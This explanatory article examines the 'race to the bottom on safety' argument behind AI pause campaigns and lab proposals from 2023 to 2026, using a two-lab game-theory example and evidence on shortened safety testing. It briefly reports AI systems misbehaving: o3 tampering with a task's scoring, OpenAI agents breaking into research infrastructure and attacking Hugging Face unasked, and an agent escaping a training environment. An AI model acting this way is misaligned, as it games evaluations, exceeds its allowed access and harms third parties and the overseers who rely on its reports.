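# The "race to the bottom on safety" argument in campaigns to pause AI and in criticism of frontier labs

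## What did the 2023 pause letter mean by an "out-of-control race"?

According to the race argument, competition stops AI companies from being careful on their own, so restraint has to come from outside or from all of them acting together. The argument reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 about a week earlier.

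According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The letter became public on 29 March. By then, the Boston broadcaster GBH reported, ChatGPT had already helped push Microsoft and Google into a race to launch similar products. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. FLI's May 2023 list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers, but not the head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

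Those three companies are the usual examples of frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models. A pause is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level of capability. Existing products stay on sale and most research continues, and FLI stressed that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its safety standard because its rivals may lower theirs, so that all of them end up with less safety than they would prefer. An AI lab lowers its standard when it does less safety work than it promised, or than it would do without rivals, to release sooner.

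### Two labs and a safety test

An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two labs are about to release models, and each chooses between full and shortened safety testing. The numbers represent how well a lab does overall, counting sales, reputation and the risk of an accident.

| | Lab B tests fully | Lab B shortens testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
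| **Lab A shortens testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B tests fully, lab A gets a payoff of 3 by also testing fully and 4 by shortening its testing, because it then reaches customers first. If B shortens its testing, A gets 1 by testing fully and 2 by shortening. A therefore does better by shortening whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. Both shorten their testing and get 2 each, although both would rather have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen without either lab being reckless.

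A promise to test fully doesn't help, because a lab still gains 1 by breaking it, but a large enough penalty does. If a lab loses *p* for shortening its tests, it gets 4 − *p* against a careful rival and 2 − *p* against a careless one. Full testing brings 3 and 1 in the same cases, so it is the better choice in both when *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, both labs test fully, each gets 3, and neither is penalized.

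But the penalty has to apply to both labs. If it applies only to A, A tests fully, B still shortens its testing, and A gets 1 while B gets 4. A lab that pauses unilaterally, without waiting for its rivals to agree, risks ending up in A's position. A common rule that binds every lab at once avoids this.

This all depends on the order of the payoffs, which is an assumption. Suppose a lab that shortens its testing alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident would ruin it or because customers prefer the safer product. Then a lab does best to test fully if its rival does (3 rather than 2.5), and to shorten its testing only if its rival does too (2 rather than 1). Labs in that situation need assurance that their rivals will test fully more than they need punishment for shortening. Anthropic makes an even more hopeful claim, that there can be a "race to the top" in which a careful and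 successful lab pushes its rivals to raise their standards.

### The demands in the letter

FLI described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build and release increasingly powerful "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. The sentence complains both that nobody can control the models and that nobody is controlling the pace of development. Only the complaint about pace is a race argument, because a lab with no rivals could still build a model it couldn't control. FLI's objection to leaving decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders" would also apply to a monopoly.

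Several of FLI's conditions make sense for the two labs. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and a penalty deters cheating only if someone can catch the offender. If a cheating lab has a one-in-four chance of being caught, a penalty of 3 averages 0.75, which is too little to deter it. At one chance in two, the average is 1.5, which is enough. The pause had to include "all key actors" for the same reason that the penalty has to apply to both A and B. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", and a government can penalize every lab, which the labs cannot do to each other. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits. The protocols would define full testing, and that definition is needed to show that a lab fell short.

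The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described milder motives for the labs than those in the table. In its FAQs, it wrote that it believed the labs "themselves would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. This is true if a lab that breaks the pause alone gets a payoff of 2.5. If it gets 4, a public commitment without enforcement fails, and the pause depends entirely on the fallback of a government moratorium.

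The six months and the GPT-4 threshold don't follow from the example. FLI argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded in the same document that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". For the threshold, it suggested judging a model's power by the computation used to train it, but gave no figure. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Her objection was reasonable, because without a figure nobody can verify that a lab has complied.

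The example also does not directly support FLI's main demand, a pause in training, because the two labs' failure is in testing before release. A rule requiring every lab to test fully would solve that problem without a pause. FLI wanted the pause to allow time to write such rules, and the claim that writing them requires a pause needs its own defence.

FLI supported the idea of a joint limit by quoting a frontier lab. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI, which OpenAI describes there as AI systems generally smarter than humans), OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast the computation used to create new models grows. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." The quotation was accurate, but OpenAI had written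 about slower growth, which is closer to pacing than to a pause. Pacing is the term lab staff and leaders have used since July 2026 for slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it.

In the letter, FLI complained that labs were building and releasing more powerful systems without adequate planning. It did not use the phrase "race to the bottom" or name any test that a lab had skipped or shortened. Speed by itself does not show that a lab did less safety work than it would have done without rivals.

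### Corner-cutting before and after the letter

FLI had written about corner-cutting years before the 2023 letter. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for the field, whose "Race Avoidance" principle calls on teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, which Conn (2017) wrote for FLI, explains the principle by arguing that the teams that develop AI first will collect the money, prestige and market power, which gives every builder an incentive to hurry. The 2023 letter quotes a different Asilomar principle, about planning for advanced AI with commensurate care.

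In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed a similar worry that the late stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter set no penalty for breaking the promise and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

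The phrase "race to the bottom" entered the campaign six months after the letter. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is FLI's president, used it in a Guardian interview in September 2023, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed*. He was explaining that intense competition had made the companies reluctant to stop. FLI's FAQs had presented the same idea in March without using the phrase.

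In October, Tegmark (2023) gave US senators a harsher account in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, saying that "perverse profit incentives" were driving reckless scaling "at the expense of safety considerations". This charge is somewhat different, because a lab that simply prefers profit to safety faces no dilemma and would not welcome a common rule, whereas labs A and B would both welcome one.

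People with quite different worries also used the phrase. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation, wants present threats from AI to get attention ahead of far-off ones. In the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, she too called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that products were appearing before anyone fully understood their behaviour.

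### Did the letter feed the hype?

The research FLI cited in the letter included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. The four responded on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking to identify synthetic media, but thought them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute DAIR, they wrote that the harms that concerned them were "real and present" and came from the people and corporations deploying automated systems. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

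They did not deny that there was a race, but wrote that it was "not a preordained path" and that the profit motive drove it, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. On this view, the letter's phrase "locked in" understates the labs' responsibility.

In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blamed the race on hype. Torres argued that enthusiasts had presented AGI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires and companies had acted on the promise, and that the same enthusiasts had then become alarmed at the speed. If Torres is right, talk of AI's enormous power raises the prize for coming first. If the lone shortener's payoff is 6 instead of 4, the penalty must be above 3 to deter a lab from shortening when its rival is careful.

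FLI answered the charge of hype in its FAQs. It assumed that AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected", but allowed that it might be wrong. It added that people who thought AGI was hype still had reason to worry about existing systems, citing researchers who showed in 2022 that a drug-design model could produce novel biochemical weapons. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the dangers were imaginary, but it does not address Torres's point about the prize. Still, the race argument does not depend on FLI's beliefs about AGI, since the two labs could just as well be shortening their tests for racial bias.

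Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, wrote in TIME that he declined to sign because the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it", though he thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. Groups such as PauseAI later asked for more.

### No lab paused

No frontier lab stopped training in response to the letter. When the six months ran out in September 2023, Google was about to release its next model, Gemini, and OpenAI was adding image features to GPT-4. Some of the letter's best-known backers had expected this. In June 2023, Musk said he had wanted to state his view for the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Tegmark said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on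 its impact*).

The labs refused to pause, as the race argument predicts, but they would also have refused if their executives had thought a pause unnecessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that a pause made little sense in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a six-month pause might not have set the company back much. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down, which left open whether they could not slow down, as the strict form of the race argument requires, or chose not to.

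By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that AI companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up", and pointed to vast investments in infrastructure. He welcomed a US executive order on AI, the first global AI safety summit and the EU's AI Act, but thought the technology had moved faster than the rules. He judged that developers had shown "beyond all doubt" that they were committed first to speed and competitive advantage, and that safety would have to come from outside. His evidence was mostly spending and lobbying, which is good enough evidence that the labs were racing but much weaker evidence of what they left undone on safety.

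Aguirre also observed that even companies that take safety seriously keep experimenting until something is clearly dangerous, and only then consider a pause. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models for two weeks.

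## What have campaigners, and later the labs, demanded on the strength of the race argument?

In May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The institute had appealed to the labs first and to governments only as a fallback, but PauseAI appealed to governments from the start and called for a pause with no end date.

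In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, PauseAI argues that AI companies are "locked in a race to the bottom" and do not put safety first, so governments have to stop them from building superhuman AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. It adds that countries are in a similar race with each other, so the pause has to be international. This requires a treaty and a meeting where countries can negotiate it. PauseAI's first goal was therefore to persuade one government to hold a summit.

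The problem is harder to solve between countries than between companies. In the two-lab example, a government could penalize both labs, but no government has authority over countries A and B, so they would have to penalize each other. One treaty PauseAI uses as a model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, in effect penalizing them. A country that can train its own AI models would not mind losing access to foreign ones, so a similar penalty would have to involve something it can't easily make, such as advanced chips.

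### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI (2024) wrote in its proposal that nobody can expect countries or companies "to risk their competitive advantage" with a long pause if others carry on. Yet it also wants individual countries to pause right now, above all the US, where virtually all the leading AI companies are. The two positions are consistent if a long pause alone would put a country's advantage at too much risk but a short one would not. A US law would bind nearly every frontier lab at once, so it would already be a common rule for competing companies, and a treaty is necessary only because countries compete too.

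PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign a treaty setting up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A lab would need the agency's approval before any training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The lab would need approval again before deploying the model, after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

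Under PauseAI's proposal, a lab could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if the system's safety "can be guaranteed". FLI had given no figure for "more powerful". PauseAI counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, takes over 10^25 calculations to train, or can be expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. A thousand chips that each manage 10^15 useful calculations a second would reach the 10^25 threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Inspectors could check the number of calculations against chip records and energy use, which PauseAI lists as ways to verify compliance, along with data centre inspections and incentives for whistleblowers.

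Capabilities are harder to check, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. But a limit on computation alone would weaken every year, since better algorithms let a lab get the same capabilities with less computation. PauseAI therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even limiting advances in hardware, before anyone can train a superintelligence on a home computer. These restrictions would be far more intrusive than a pause at a handful of companies. The proposal names no penalty for a country that breaks the treaty.

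The race argument explains why this programme's rules should cover every lab, and perhaps every country, but not why they should be so strict. The demand for guaranteed safety comes from PauseAI's belief that AI could cause human extinction, and the group accepts that if nobody ever learns to control such systems, nobody should ever train them. Someone who agrees about competition but worries less about extinction can support much weaker rules.

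PauseAI got the summits it wanted. The UK announced one five weeks after the group's first protest, and in November 2023 all 28 countries attending signed a non-binding declaration that acknowledged AI's risks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. PauseAI was unimpressed, and noted that companies had ignored earlier voluntary commitments. France dropped "Safety" from the name of the next summit, held in February 2025. Even before that summit began, PauseAI thought it was unlikely to produce the regulation the group wanted.

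### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI also asked for more in October 2025, when it published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would surpass people in nearly all cognitive domains. The prohibition would last until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had backed the 2023 letter, signed the statement, as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the businessman Richard Branson.

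The new demand, a ban on superintelligence, would last longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023 but cover less. Labs could still train models far more powerful than GPT-4, as long as they fell short of superintelligence. The ban would also require a law, because a company can stop only its own work. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a ban in Britain's House of Commons, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did the same in the US Congress.

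The demand itself does not mention a race or competition. Its short preamble refers to people who oppose a "rush to superintelligence", which is a complaint about speed rather than competition. Someone could sign without believing that the labs are cutting corners, or even that they compete. The race argument supports the demand by giving a reason to think the labs won't hold back without a law.

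### Lab employees ask for a way to slow down

By 2026 people inside the labs were making the same argument about competition. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control AI systems. They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment.

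The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that slowing down would be possible if it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down. This modest request fits the race argument well, because a lab that wants to slow down only if its rivals do needs a way to check whether they have.

Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in which no actor would stop unilaterally, and wanted coordination to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to voluntarily start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

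### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the company Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Competition has a smaller place in the essay. Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, "can make these risks more acute", which implies that the risks would exist without it.

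His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

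Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators immediately, without waiting for other labs. It made limits on speed depend on other labs, and Amodei added that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. A company caught in a race would divide its promises this way, because it would lose little ground to rivals by letting in evaluators but could lose a lot by slowing down alone.

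Amodei described pacing as labs taking enough time to make their models safe, with evaluators confirming it. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

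*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. By Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours. Their speed is less surprising given that rival labs all prefer the outcome in which everyone is careful, and none of them gives anything up by saying so. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described disagreement in the wider industry about a coordinated slowdown.

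### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, have both an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

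The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and its reported terms include no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the reported terms include nothing like his limits on the rate of progress.

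### Proposals for speed limits and capability limits

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and provide for pacing the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

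Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

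OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to each word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were 2, a lab would have to prove its safeguards before building a model that scored 1.9. Scores are comparable only if every lab tests its models on the same text.

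OpenAI said that competition "drives progress", gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, but it also argued that cautious labs need shared rules so as not to fall behind. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company offered itself as an example. In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

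Altman and Brockman's proposal is still only a principle. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Labs A and B need answers to all three questions to escape their dilemma.

| Who | Date | What competition does | Demand | Who must act | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter | March 2023 | Locks labs in an "out-of-control race" | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | Labs, or failing them governments | No |
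| PauseAI | October 2024 version | Makes a long pause alone too costly | Pause until safety is guaranteed | All UN member states | Yes, if they sign |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | No claim | Prohibition until scientific consensus and public buy-in | Lawmakers | Only through new laws |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Presses companies and countries not to slow down alone | Tools for pacing | US government, with other countries | No |
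| Amodei | September 2026 | Makes AI's risks more acute | Evaluators, limits on speed, global coordination | Labs, then governments | Only Anthropic's own promise on evaluators |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | No claim in the reported terms | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Six companies | "Morally" |
| Amodei | November 2026 | Drives a race to the bottom | Law with five elements | US lawmakers | Yes, if passed |
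| Altman and Brockman | November 2026 | Drives progress but leaves cautious labs behind | Agreed limits on capability | Frontier labs | Not specified |

### Whom would pacing serve?

The campaigners had made their main objection to voluntary measures before the labs proposed any of this. When the White House was considering government oversight of pre-release testing in May 2026, FLI's Anthony Aguirre took this as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The accord four months later was still self-regulation. PauseAI's complaint about ignored commitments also applies to the accord, and to any promise a lab makes about itself. Neither objection applies to Amodei's proposed law, but that law would fall well short of PauseAI's demand because labs could keep training more powerful models without guaranteeing their safety.

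In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a few firms within it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. Compliance costs could give large firms such an advantage. If evaluators and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it.

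Anthropic replied at the time that it had supported a California law whose main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 also include terms that a company seeking protection would probably leave out. He wanted states to be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and wrote that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, strongly agreed with Amodei on both points.

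This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the charge. But a limit on the rate of progress could help the leading labs even if the law were written in good faith. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival 80, and a rule lets each improve by 10% a year. After a year they are at 110 and 88. The rival can never catch up while both grow as fast as the rule allows. A fixed ceiling of 120 would help the rival instead, since the leader would have to wait there while the rival closed the gap. Amodei's limits on the rate of progress are closer to the first rule. The thresholds that Altman and Brockman propose are closer to the second, at least until a lab proves its safeguards work and moves past the threshold.

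Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read this as an admission that pacing protects the labs that are already ahead. But preserving that advantage is also consistent with the race argument, since a lab has less reason to resist a rule that leaves its position intact. The labs' self-interest therefore doesn't show that pacing is a bad idea, but it is a good reason not to let them choose the limits. OpenAI accepts that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, though the yardstick so far comes from OpenAI's own chief scientist.

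## Have labs cut safety corners to ship first?

Lab leaders who call for common limits say that competition puts cautious labs at a disadvantage. Their critics say that labs have already cut corners to release sooner. To prove this in a particular case, a critic has to show that the lab did less safety work or did it late, that it fell short of what it had promised, and that competition was the reason. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a lab may break its promises through carelessness rather than competition, or it may respond to competition by promising less so that it doesn't break any promises.

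### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week with newer models.

OpenAI's own account of o3, which it was about to release, partly supports the report. OpenAI wrote that METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had evaluated earlier versions of o3 over 15 days. Six months is about twelve times as long, but METR was only one of several outside testers, and OpenAI also ran its own tests.

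OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. This is a reasonable answer for tests that a team repeats on every model, but a weaker one for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with 15 days would find such capabilities only if they already knew what to look for. METR's short evaluation still caught o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one task, although METR did not conclude that the model posed significant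 catastrophic risks.

OpenAI had also promised to test whether its models could be misused, for example to help with biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning a copy of the model, which means training it further, to see how dangerous someone could make it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI responded that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

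Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He was still glad that the company had updated the document. OpenAI may have fallen short of its old promise with earlier models, but o3 was the first model released under the new, weaker one.

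The evidence about motive is mixed. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, but one of them gave a different reason for the hurry: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." A company with eager customers would feel that pressure even if it had no competitors.

The criticism of Google concerns publication more than testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, brief safety report about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. The Seoul commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for a model's safety report, which makes a breach hard to prove. When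 a report is late, outsiders can't examine the tests until people are already using the model, and they can't tell from the delay alone what caused it.

OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, saw a pattern of companies launching models well before publishing the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it.

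### Promises that depend on rivals

Evidence of competitive pressure is much easier to find in the labs' written policies. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. This applies to two levels of capability. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model could create new kinds of threat.

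OpenAI set four conditions for lowering its own safeguards in response to a rival. It would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

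This reasoning makes some sense for criminal use, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less crime if criminals can already get an unprotected model elsewhere. It works less well for a model that might cause harm without human direction, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first.

The last condition also limits the damage less than it seems to, because labs could still lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful lab. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a rival's score 60. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards to 61. If the rival has the same rule, it can't respond by lowering its own further. But if a third lab without such a rule released a model with safeguards of 20, both careful labs could drop to about 21, provided they judged that the overall risk would not rise.

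Tegmark said of the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The clause shows that OpenAI considered its rivals' conduct a legitimate reason to do less safety work. It did not itself reduce any of that work, and OpenAI would have to make a public announcement before relying on it.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar concession by removing the unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable its models become. It had promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whatever other labs did. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, Anthropic reasoned that pausing alone would put it behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)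 publishes, replied that looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages labs to loosen them again.

This is the clearest case of competition changing a lab's safety policy, because the lab gave competition as the reason. Anthropic declined to take the position of the careful lab in the two-lab example. But the case does not show that Anthropic tested any model less. Anthropic also didn't break its promise by withdrawing it, although a promise gives little assurance if the company withdraws it when it becomes hard to keep. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI, but that leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

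Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". On her reading, Anthropic simply wanted customers and would have wanted them even without a race.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

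No court has ruled on this, and a ruling for California might not settle most of the corner-cutting charge. A lab's safeguards can be inadequate even if it has spent more on them than ever before, and a court can find a company negligent without asking whether competition rushed it. The documents the suit uncovers could be more useful than the ruling, since internal messages about deadlines would be better evidence of motive than anonymous interviews.

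OpenAI had already acknowledged that the incident highlighted the growing risks of capable AI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described work to secure its research environments and monitor more of its models' reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. A company determined to spend as little as possible on safety would be reluctant to accept that increase, but OpenAI accepted it only after its agents had attacked someone.

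### Grades from a campaigner

FLI tries to compare the labs more systematically in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The panel used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five did worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

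FLI chose what to grade, and it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so low grades help its case. This is a reason to be careful with the overall level of the grades, but it doesn't explain why some labs did better than others. The index also measures a lab's practices at only one moment. A lab with a D could have cut its safety work, never done much, or improved from an F. The grades don't distinguish between these cases and can't show that competition caused any of them.

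### Is Anthropic a "safe AI company"?

Anthropic ranked first in the index, but eleven months later FLI's chair and chief executive both signed a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The two judgements are compatible if even the highest-ranked lab falls short on safety.

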